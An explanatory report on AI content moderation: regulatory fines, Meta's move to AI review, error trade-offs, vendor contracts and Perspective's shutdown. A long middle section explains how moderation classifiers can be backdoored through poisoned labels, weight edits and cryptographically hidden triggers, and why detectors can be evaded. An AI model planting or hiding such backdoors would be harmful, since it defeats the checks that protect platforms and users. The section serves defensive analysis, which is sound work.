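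The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* allows penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £1 million in revenue could in theory be fined 18 times that, but the Act also requires the penalty to be proportionate to the failure. Actual penalties in 2025 and 2026 have varied widely.

| Date | Company | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
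| October 2025 | 4chan, a message board | £20,000 plus a daily charge | Not answering the UK regulator's request for information |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million | Misleading verification badges and too little openness about adverts and data |
| By July 2026 | Temu, a marketplace | €200 million | Breaching EU rules on illegal goods |
| July 2026 | AliExpress, a marketplace | €550 million | Failing to stop sales of illegal and unsafe products |
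| September 2026 | A pornography provider | £730,000 | No age checks (£700,000) and no reply to an information request (£30,000) |

None of these decisions punished one missed post. Chávarri (*La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026) describes AliExpress's offence as a failure to supervise sales of unsafe or illegal products. The fine was the largest under the DSA at the time (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026).

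Temu's case shows what a regulator may ask for after a fine. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the company's plan in October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has to analyse the risks specific to its marketplace, use reliable metrics to test whether its measures work, and assess the limits of its moderation.

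In its preliminary case against Meta in December 2026, the European Commission alleges similar faults. It accuses Meta of not sufficiently assessing tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures, and of failing to learn from earlier experience even though the risk hardly changed over four annual risk reports. It also says Meta lacked adequate measures against fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk. Meta can reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. A large platform can also avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

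Dividing a €550 million penalty by the number of missed adverts would give a misleading value for C_FN in the cost rule, because one more missed advert adds almost nothing to the expected fine. Failing to study a known evasion tactic could add a great deal to it, and a stricter threshold doesn't correct that failure.

In the UK, the regulator Ofcom (2026) announced the £730,000 fine in September, and the provider has since introduced age checks. A separate update from Ofcom (2026) describes the first of X's quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users report. But Griffiths (2026) says in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, that fines can be particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no UK assets. Ofcom can't currently get a court order restricting a site solely for failing to pay a fine, so some companies may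 in practice pay almost nothing in penalties for a breach.

### Meta moves review to AI

Meta argues that better software can reduce both kinds of error. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier tools covered about 80 languages.

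The change accelerated. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including integrity staff, according to APC. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta aimed to pass 90% for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

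Meta's main evidence is its claim that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If reviewers found 1,000 violations and made 100 mistakes, the AI would find 1,100 and make 87. Changing the threshold on the same classifier could not improve both numbers. But Meta gives only averages, without the underlying error rates or a breakdown by language. The number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, total mistakes rise by 74%.

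Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often removed content wrongly, especially when they misread nuance in languages other than English. They also said that users now find mistakes harder to correct, as Harrison Dupré recounts. These accounts point to real problems but don't show how common they are or whether human reviewers made fewer errors.

Individual cases show the harm a wrongful flag can do. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review. After hackers seized her accounts, the organiser of a Juneteenth group lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She recovered them only when the *New York Times*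 intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If that's true, the cases are poor evidence against the new systems, though they still show what happens when an appeal fails. It's unclear how much say people still have in such appeals. In March, Meta wrote that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but Constantin reports that the company planned to give AI more power over appeals.

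### Which error is worse?

Civil-liberties groups object to treating wrongful flags as a minor cost. According to leaked Meta documents cited by York and McSherry (2026) in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, the company's terrorism classifiers incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since Meta is unlikely to have deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The same systems often failed to detect hate speech, so Arabic speakers suffered from both errors.

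The average harm from a wrongful flag can be as misleading as the average harm from a miss. Most mistaken removals do little harm, but a few can destroy a livelihood or erase a record of a war crime. Human Rights Watch wrote in a 2020 report, quoted by EFF, that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. Setting C_FP to 1 for every post leaves out these severe cases.

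*Automation in Moderation*, a law paper, argues that rules encouraging platforms to automate moderation harm civil liberties and expand platforms' power over speech. It also warns that the new techniques create sources of information for surveillance. The cost rule shows how such regulatory pressure could work. Suppose a wrongful removal costs society 1 and a miss costs 19, but the platform bears only 0.2 of the first cost and all of the second, because regulators fine it for misses. The platform's best threshold is then about 0.01 instead of 0.05, and it will remove more permitted posts than is best for society. Peers notes that the DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess risks to human rights, which offers some counterweight.

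Other critics worry more about missed violations. APC fears that cuts to Meta's safety teams will endanger people in South Asia, and a former Meta trainer argues that human reviewers remain essential for protecting children (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*).

The two camps disagree about which error is worse, but both want people to stay involved. EFF recommends that automated systems help moderators instead of replacing them, and that people decide appeals promptly. But human reviewers also miss violations, such as the Holocaust-denial post they twice left up.

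## Can anyone tell whether a finished classifier has been tampered with?

Nobody can currently prove that a finished moderation classifier has no backdoor. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they include its trigger. Specialised detectors find many of the backdoors that researchers plant, but some detectors fail when the attacker trains the model slightly differently. Cryptographers have proved that a malicious trainer can, under certain conditions, hide a backdoor from every practical test. Records of how a vendor built a classifier can expose some tampering that tests can't.

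### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a vendor tests a classifier on n randomly chosen violations and the classifier catches them all. If its true failure rate on such content is p, the chance of catching all n is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 tests and no failures, that upper limit is about 0.1%.

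The limit applies only to the kind of content in the tests. The gardening forum's classifier could catch 3,000 ordinary umbrella adverts in a row and still pass every advert containing "greetings from Oslo". Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, demonstrated this with three freely available image-moderation models. They had AI agents edit the models' weights so that a faint visual pattern made the models rate harmful images as safe. On three public test collections, the models' scores without the pattern changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the pattern was added, 93–100% of the images that a model would otherwise have flagged got through.

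Testers are unlikely to guess a well-chosen trigger. The trigger Bowers and colleagues planted in their guard models included a random 20-character password. With 62 possible letters and digits for each character, there are 62^20, or about 7 × 10^35, such passwords. Someone trying a billion per second would need more than 10^19 years to try them all.

However, testers may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that some other words also produced harmful replies from two backdoored chatbots. An attacker can train a classifier to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, but Bowers and colleagues needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 to do this, which gives anyone reviewing the data more to find.

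### Reviewing the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can look for false labels. The table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one of 32 poisoned examples. The smaller training set in the table is about as big as the largest one Bowers and colleagues used in their main experiment.

| Training examples | Examples reviewed | Chance of seeing a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
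| 33,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 33,000 | 5,000 | over 99% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 15% |

The reviewer must also recognise the example as poisoned and not dismiss it as an annotator's mistake.

Software can read the whole set, but it can miss an attack if it is looking for something else. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tested two automated reviewers on transcripts from training an AI agent, some of which contained suspicious tool calls. Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of 409 responses, none of them part of the attack. A general-purpose language model flagged 22 transcripts and was right about one. Both were looking mainly for ordinary harmful content. A reviewer told to look for unusual tool calls would probably have done much better.

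In moderation data, a more specific search might look for examples whose labels differ from the predictions of a second, independently trained classifier. That should find many false labels, along with many labels that are merely debatable. It would miss clean-label poison, because those examples are correctly labeled. Other methods compare how the trained model represents examples that share a label, and flag any small group of outliers.

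None of this helps a buyer who receives only the finished model, and it can't reveal backdoors like those in *TrojanMaxxing*, which involved no poisoned training data.

### Searching for a phrase that flips verdicts

Someone who has the model's weights can search for the trigger directly. The search looks for a short text t that makes this average as small as possible:

L(t) = average over known violations x of −log(1 − f(x + t))

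Here f(x + t) is the classifier's score for violation x with t added. L is small when adding t gives nearly every violation a low score. A program starts with an arbitrary t, calculates which changes would reduce L fastest, makes one, and repeats. Ideally, it would find "greetings from Oslo" when run on the forum's classifier. An analyst who saw that one short phrase got almost any advert past the classifier would suspect a backdoor.

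In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues released about 800 backdoored language models for testing such searches. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some work as simple guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", with a backdoor that makes them label harmful prompts safe. Others have backdoors that stop them refusing harmful requests or make their answers hostile. The researchers assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model.

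They tried three searches of the kind described above, but none recovered a planted trigger, and the searches instead found strings that made the models misbehave for other reasons. They had more success with a cruder method, in which they added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these additions by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

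Those results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the list already contained the trigger and the program inserted each candidate in the position used in training. A real defender could try each token on its own, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, and even a short trigger like "greetings from Oslo" is longer than two tokens. Most of the models were also trained on data that was 10% poisoned, about 100 times the share in Bowers and colleagues' largest training set.

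A high-ranking candidate may not be a trigger. In one of the backdoored safety classifiers, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed "unsafe" to "safe", so its rank was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked only 23rd. The search can still expose a defective model without identifying its backdoor, since no vendor should release a guard model that random words can bypass. But it can't show that someone tampered with the model, because the flip tokens that HiddenLayer found had the same effect and nobody had planted them.

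Hughes and colleagues reduced the false leads by measuring how much each candidate trigger weakened the mathematical link between the prompt and the parameters behind the behaviour of concern. Real triggers usually weakened it a lot, and most false leads did not. They set the cut-off at 0.70 when describing the method but report this result at 0.80, so the result needs testing on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

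*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that doesn't need a list of candidate triggers. The scanner gets a language model to reproduce poisoned examples the model has memorised, looks for phrases that recur in them, and tests those phrases as triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also needs a model that writes text, so it would be of little use on a classifier that returns only a score.

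Some backdoors are triggered by a combination of conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes one that activates only when a prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a position on policy, so no single word or phrase would reveal it.

### Comparing what happens inside the model

A classifier turns a post into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it gives a score. A trigger may leave a recognisable pattern in them even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors trained on activations could predict when the backdoor in certain language models was about to take effect. The detectors ranked those cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, and some did so without being trained on any triggered examples. These were controlled experiments,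 and an attacker who knew about the detector might train the backdoor to avoid it.

Someone who detects the pattern may still be unable to switch the backdoor off. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Many internal features became active whenever the trigger appeared, which made them useful for detecting it, but disabling those features rarely stopped the switch. The researchers had more success with features in the main stream of information passed between layers.

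Other detectors examine only the weights. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to each model's weights and asked whether anyone had edited them. The agent couldn't run the model or compare it with a clean copy. It flagged all seven altered models and no unaltered ones, mostly by noticing a few layers whose weights stood out from those of neighbouring layers. This is encouraging, but with so few altered models, the agent's true miss rate could be as high as a third. Nobody had tried to hide the edits from the agent, and a backdoor learned from poisoned data might not leave traces concentrated in a few layers.

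A platform can also compare the outputs of two classifiers that different people trained on separate data. In the earlier example, 200 of 10 million daily posts, or one in 50,000, contained the trigger. Suppose the two classifiers disagree about 1% of posts, including nearly all the triggered ones. Reviewers who looked only at disagreements would find the trigger in about one post in 500. But this works only after someone has started using the trigger, so it can't rule out tampering before a classifier is released. It could also fail if both classifiers came from the same poisoned base model.

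### Asking the classifier for its reasons

A buyer with black-box access can't inspect activations or weights, but if the classifier is a language model, the buyer can ask it to explain each verdict. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, found that when a backdoor changes the verdict, the explanation often doesn't fit the text. For example, the forum's classifier might pass an umbrella advert as "a friendly question about tulips", although the advert contains none of those words.

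The method gives each explanation a drift score, which is 1 minus its overlap with the text. The overlap is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that appear in the text, or a second measure of word similarity if that is higher. The buyer calculates these scores for 256 clean examples, then sends a new item to a reviewer if its drift is unusually high for the verdict it received.

The tests covered two language models and four kinds of backdoor. On toxic comments, fewer than 2% of texts containing a trigger both received the attacker's chosen verdict and escaped the check, which wrongly flagged 2.5–3.7% of clean texts. That is a good result for an experiment, but on a platform with 10 million posts a day, wrongly flagging 3% would send 300,000 posts to reviewers daily.

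The method did much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give plausible explanations. Liu and Zou tested this on news articles and added further checks, such as whether the model would reach the same verdict from only the passages it quoted. Even when the combined checks flagged 10% of clean articles, they missed 46–63% of the attacks. When they flagged 20%, they still missed 43–51%. The extra checks rely on the compromised model's own answers, so they can't establish why it reached a verdict.

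### A detector that went from 100% to 0%

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a detector's success can depend on the way researchers build their test models. The three detectors it examined caught 69–81% of the backdoored models in a standard test set. The team then built its own backdoored classifiers for hate speech and film reviews, using three kinds of trigger and varying how intensely each classifier trained on the poisoned data.

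More intense training cut one backdoor detector's accuracy on hate speech from 100% to 0%. The detector had learned from statistics about the weights of 100 example models, half of them poisoned and all trained in typical ways. The more intense training pushed the weights so far from their usual values that these examples no longer helped it.

The other two detectors searched for the trigger. After intense training, a classifier responded only to text very close to the exact trigger, so the search had no partial successes to guide it. After unusually light training, the trigger still worked but had a weaker effect, so a detector could find it without recognising it as a trigger. Both kinds of training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons with typical training. One of the two detectors found almost no backdoors in the film-review classifiers even after typical training.

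These classifiers are small by today's standards, and newer detectors may do better. But the same problem could affect any detector tested only on backdoors its makers planted, since an attacker can keep changing the backdoor until the detector misses it.

### A backdoor that no efficient test finds

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The paper's two main results make different assumptions about what the tester can see.

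The first applies to any classifier and assumes black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever verdict the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

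The umbrella shop could use its key to adjust small details of an advert, such as punctuation or spacing, until they formed a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Even someone who had seen many of the shop's adverts couldn't sign a new one, so a blocklist of known triggers wouldn't stop new ones. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does. Someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, because this version doesn't hide it.

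The second result holds even when the tester has the complete model and its training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. The first layer's weights in these networks are random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only the layer after them. The malicious trainer uses the correct algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the classifier's decision on any input by adding a small change. The change is the same every time, so comparing one altered input with its original is enough to reveal it.

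Training a modern moderation classifier usually updates all its layers, and the paper doesn't establish whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values would survive that. The theorem therefore shows only that no efficient detector can work in all cases, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, and some backdoors may still be detectable.

Further training may not help the buyer either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can build any neural network so that the standard training method leaves all its weights unchanged. A buyer would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

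Backdoors planted only through false labels are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they can't use a rule that is easy for the attacker to install but too hard for a defender to learn. The attacker has to teach the classifier which inputs contain a trigger, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could learn the same rule by running the same training.

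Experiments with four language models are consistent with the proof. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models detected triggers with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both did no better than guessing. For BITE, the clean-label attack described earlier, which Kaneko adapted to use false labels, accuracy was 90% for the backdoor and 88% for the defender.

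Kaneko's result helps most after someone has discovered an attack. A platform that had collected enough triggered posts could learn the general rule behind them and block variants it hadn't seen. A vendor checking a new classifier normally has no triggered posts to learn from, and the proof doesn't provide a way to get them. It also doesn't cover backdoors planted by editing weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

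*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US government research programme that began with detecting backdoors and later put more emphasis on mitigating them. If a mitigation takes few resources and does little harm to a clean model, a buyer can apply it without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

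They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from 0 after 99, and gets 15% of questions wrong. Suppose someone may have sabotaged its answer to 20 + 30. The user can avoid that question by picking a random number, say 47, and asking for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83. The user then asks for 67 + 83, which gives 50, the same as 20 + 30. If each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, all three are right at least 55% of the time. The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, without knowing which questions the program gets wrong.

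The 2024 paper extends this approach to some machine-learning tasks. For instance, if the correct answers are a nearly linear function of the input, the defender can query the model at random points on a line through the input and work out the correct answer from its outputs. The method works even against an undetectable backdoor and needs only black-box access.

But it depends on the correct answers following a fairly simple mathematical rule. The proofs cover relationships close to a straight line or a polynomial, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Whether a post is hateful can depend on sarcasm, context and who is speaking, and nobody has shown that such judgements follow a rule this simple. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in real systems.

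More practical treatments have had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the components that let their models relate words to one another. This cut the success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a knowledge test. Removing 90% of these components made a different kind of backdoor, which makes a model's answers negative, more effective.

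Dabholkar and colleagues stored the weights of their altered moderation models at two reduced levels of numerical precision. One model kept its backdoor at both levels. In another, the lower level disabled the backdoor and left 98% of ordinary verdicts unchanged, but the higher level made nearly all its output unreadable. A buyer who tried this would need to retest the classifier and still couldn't tell from those tests whether the backdoor was gone.

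### What records can add

Records show whether anyone changed the data or the model at a particular stage. One of the simplest is a cryptographic hash of the training data, which, unlike a perceptual hash, changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If the forum records the hash when it approves a data set and checks it again just before training, it will notice if an employee has added 32 adverts in between, but not if the adverts were already there when it approved the data.

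Two-person approval makes that less likely, since an insider needs a colleague's approval to add or relabel examples. It works only if the colleague reads the changes. Meta's procedure for banning images also required two reviewers to agree, and the Colombian police cartoon still ended up in its image bank. Even so, a log of who proposed and approved each change would help investigators trace poisoned examples.

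A vendor can sign the finished model's file so that a buyer can use the vendor's public key to check that it hasn't changed since. This would catch an attacker who downloaded a classifier, edited its weights and put the altered copy in place of the original. But it wouldn't show whether the file was clean when the vendor signed it, so a classifier that an insider had already poisoned would still have a valid signature. The buyer also needs to know which key belongs to the vendor, since an attacker could publish an altered model under a similar name and sign it with a different key.

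In reproducible training, the vendor records the data, code, settings and random numbers used to train the model, and someone else repeats the training to see whether it produces the same model. If an employee had edited the weights afterwards, the two would differ. Differences in how computers round numbers can also cause small variations, so whoever compares the models must decide how much variation to accept. Repeating the training can be expensive. If the recorded data is poisoned, the new model will have the same backdoor, so the comparison won't reveal it.

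| Tampering | Record that could expose it | How it could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| False labels added after approval | Hash of the approved data | Nobody checks the hash before training |
| False labels added before approval | Two-person approval and a log of changes | The second person doesn't recognise them |
| Weights edited before signing | Reproducible training | Nobody repeats the training |
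| Model file replaced after signing | Vendor's signature | The buyer trusts the wrong key |
| Random numbers chosen by the attacker | Proof of where the numbers came from | The checker reuses the vendor's numbers |

The last row follows from the 2022 theorem. A vendor could prove that it had run the right algorithm on the right data and still have planted a backdoor through its choice of random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the numbers, that the vendor could prove it had drawn them fairly, or that several organisations could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. A mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules can also spare the buyer from repeating it, but producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. These methods suit a vendor that only supplies computing power and follows the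 buyer's instructions. They are much harder to apply when the buyer also relies on the vendor to choose the data and design the training.

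## What do vendors promise, and what is left to the buyer?

Vendors keep the records that would expose tampering, so buyers usually can't see them and have to rely on the vendor's documents, the contract, and their own tests. In their standard terms, OpenAI and Microsoft promise little about how many violations a classifier will catch, and they generally cap damages at about a year's fees. The publishers of free, downloadable guard models promise even less, though buyers can examine those models much more closely.

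### What the standard terms offer

The table compares two hosted services, which run on the vendor's computers, with two guard models that anyone can download. The contract terms for the hosted services come from the standard customer agreements of OpenAI (May 2025 version) and Microsoft.

| | OpenAI's moderation model | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
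| Accuracy claim | A score for each category, from 0.64 to 0.95 | No general figure | Benchmark scores |
| Evasion tests | None reported | None reported | Meta warns that attacks may get past Llama Guard |
| Training data | General description | No description | General description |
| Notice of changes | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | Microsoft may make "commercially reasonable changes" | A downloaded copy stays the same |
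| Warranty | Service matches its documentation | Service meets its service-level agreement | None |
| Cap on damages | Payments over 12 months | Fees over 12 months, or $5,000 for a free product | Publisher excludes liability as far as the law allows |
| Left to the customer | Checking that verdicts are accurate and suitable | Testing on real data, choosing severity levels, monitoring | All testing and monitoring |

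The accuracy scores come from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Each is the area under a precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from catching almost no violations to catching all of them. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that guesses at random scores about the share of violations in the test set. OpenAI's model scores 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment. A buyer can't work out from these scores what the recall will be at the threshold it chooses. The scores cover only text, although the model also accepts images, and they date from September 2024.

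OpenAI builds the training data partly from de-identified real-world content, which experts label, and partly from synthetic examples. The real-world content may give outsiders some influence over the model. The document describes OpenAI's work on demographic bias but no tests for poisoning.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety is more open about evasion, warning that the service may miss violations in edited images and may be slow to recognise new kinds of language. Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure because performance depends on the customer's content, and it tells customers to test the service on real data before using it. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples for each category. But even if the classifier caught all 50 violations in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 6%, by the 3/n rule.

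Buyers can easily miss some gaps unless they read the technical instructions closely. OpenAI tells developers that several categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text, so an image sent without text always scores 0 for them. A platform that applied a hate threshold to its users' pictures would flag none, and might take the zeros to mean the pictures were harmless. The service can also return an error instead of a score, and the buyer must decide whether its software then holds the post or lets it through.

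### A warranty that a backdoored classifier could meet

OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" and otherwise provides them "as is". A classifier with a backdoor might well satisfy this warranty, since its accuracy scores could match the published ones.

Microsoft offers a still narrower warranty, that an online service will meet its service-level agreement. Such agreements usually cover whether a service is running, not whether its verdicts are right. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, also bases its credits on uptime. It takes 10% off the next month's usage invoice if uptime falls below 99.99%, 15% if below 99.9%, and 25% if below 99%, in which case it also offers a review of the service.

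Suppose a platform pays £200,000 a year in equal monthly instalments on these terms. A ten-hour outage in a 30-day month would cut uptime to 98.6% and earn the platform a credit of about £4,200. The platform would earn no credit on this scale if the classifier ran all month without interruption but passed every scam advert that contained a trigger.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's liability caps both have exceptions, such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's cap is the total the customer paid it over the previous 12 months. If the gardening forum used the free moderation model and bought nothing else, its cap would be zero. Microsoft's cap for a free product is $5,000. Its usual cap counts only the fees for the product concerned, whereas spending on OpenAI's language models also raises OpenAI's cap for moderation.

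These limits seem stable. Microsoft used much the same ones in an online subscription agreement last updated in 2019. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the contract, reports that the January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap.

Microsoft warns that its online services aren't designed for uses in which a failure could lead to death or serious injury. Customers who use them that way do so at their own risk and must cover Microsoft's costs, without a cap, if someone brings a claim. Azure AI Content Safety has a self-harm category, and a missed post about suicide could plausibly contribute to a death. It is unclear whether ordinary moderation of such posts counts as a high-risk use, so a platform that depends on the service for this purpose should ask Microsoft before signing.

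### A £50 million penalty and a £200,000 contract

Suppose the same platform has a revenue of £500 million. Its maximum penalty under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of that, or £50 million. If the vendor's failure led to that penalty, a cap of one year's fees would cover at most £200,000, or 0.4% of it. The same cap would cover at most 27% of a £730,000 penalty, the size of the one Ofcom announced in September 2026.

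The platform might not recover even that much. It would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult when the vendor didn't promise to catch any particular violation. Both agreements also exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and a court might treat a fine as an indirect loss or refuse to let a company pass it on to a supplier. OpenAI's exclusion of indirect losses doesn't apply if OpenAI breaches its security commitments, but the 12-month cap still does.

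A much higher cap looks dangerous to a vendor because one mistake can affect every customer at once. A vendor with 1,000 customers like this one has £200 million in annual revenue. If a backdoor in its classifier exposed each customer to a £50 million penalty and the vendor had to pay in full, it would owe £50 billion, or 250 years of revenue. Even under the usual cap, it could owe a full year's revenue.

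Buyers would also have to pay for better cover. If the vendor's mistakes had a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing one customer a £50 million penalty, the expected cost would be £100,000 a year per customer. A vendor that accepted full liability would have to raise the £200,000 fee by half to cover that cost, and by more to cover the risk of all the claims arriving together.

### What Perspective's users could not control

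Perspective, the toxicity classifier in several of the evasion experiments, shows how dependent a buyer can become on a vendor, even without an attack. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the *New York Times*, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, provided it free. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

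Jigsaw also retrained Perspective while people were relying on it, without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

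A platform that kept the same threshold through such an update could have seen its removals drop sharply, even if its users posted the same things as before. Its staff might have suspected an evasion campaign or a poisoned model, and would have struggled to rule out either unless they knew the vendor had changed the classifier.

Buyers could misread the scores too. Jigsaw normalised them against a data set in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a data set, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where only 2.7% of posts are violations, as in the Bluesky sample, the odds become

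9 × (0.027 / 0.973) ≈ 0.25

which is a probability of about 20%. This assumes that the platform's posts resemble Jigsaw's data in every way except prevalence. A buyer who put 0.9 into the cost rule for thresholds would greatly overestimate the chance of a violation.

Perspective's remaining users need a replacement. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, staff have suggested general-purpose language models instead of its Perspective plugin. A platform that switches can't simply reuse its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different on the new classifier. Ideally, it would run both on the same posts while Perspective is still available, then have people check the posts on which the classifiers disagree. After the closure, a platform can still compare a replacement with the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released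 for 5.9 million pieces of text. Those scores include Perspective's mistakes, so the comparison can't show which classifier is more accurate.

OpenAI has tried to make its updates less disruptive. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* says that scores now represent the probability of a violation, so thresholds should work "very similarly" with later models. In its current instructions, OpenAI is more cautious, telling developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Even if the new scores are calibrated on average, they may not be for one language or one kind of abuse, so a buyer still has to retest after an update, which it can do promptly only if it knows about the update.

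### Who should answer for which failure?

Vendors have good reasons not to accept responsibility for every violation a classifier misses. They don't write the buyer's rules or choose its thresholds, and they can't control what its users post. For example, the 36 missed violations that Singh and colleagues traced got through because of Bluesky's thresholds and rules, not Hive's scores. Vendors also can't promise to stop every evasion attack, because someone may invent a new one after the buyer signs the contract.

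The buyer of a hosted service can't inspect the training data for poisoning, but the vendor can restrict who edits it and record every change. The vendor may also have limited knowledge of the data if it bought its labels or built the classifier on another company's base model. Each company's contract may then cap its supplier's liability, while the platform at the end of the chain answers to the regulator.

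It makes sense to assign each check to whoever can do it well at the lowest cost. For some checks, that means splitting the work between the vendor and the buyer.

| Check | What the vendor can do | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of training data | Restrict edits, log changes, compare the data with an approved hash | Ask for an independent auditor's findings |
| Origin of the base model | Record its source and verify its signature | Verify the signature if it downloads the classifier |
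| Evasion tests | Run a standard set of attacks on every version | Test altered posts in its own users' languages and slang |
| Threshold choice | Provide calibrated scores | Measure errors on its own posts and decide what each costs |
| Monitoring | Look for unusual patterns across customers | Search samples of live posts for missed violations |
| Incident notice | Tell every customer about a compromised version | Report groups of misses that share a strange feature |
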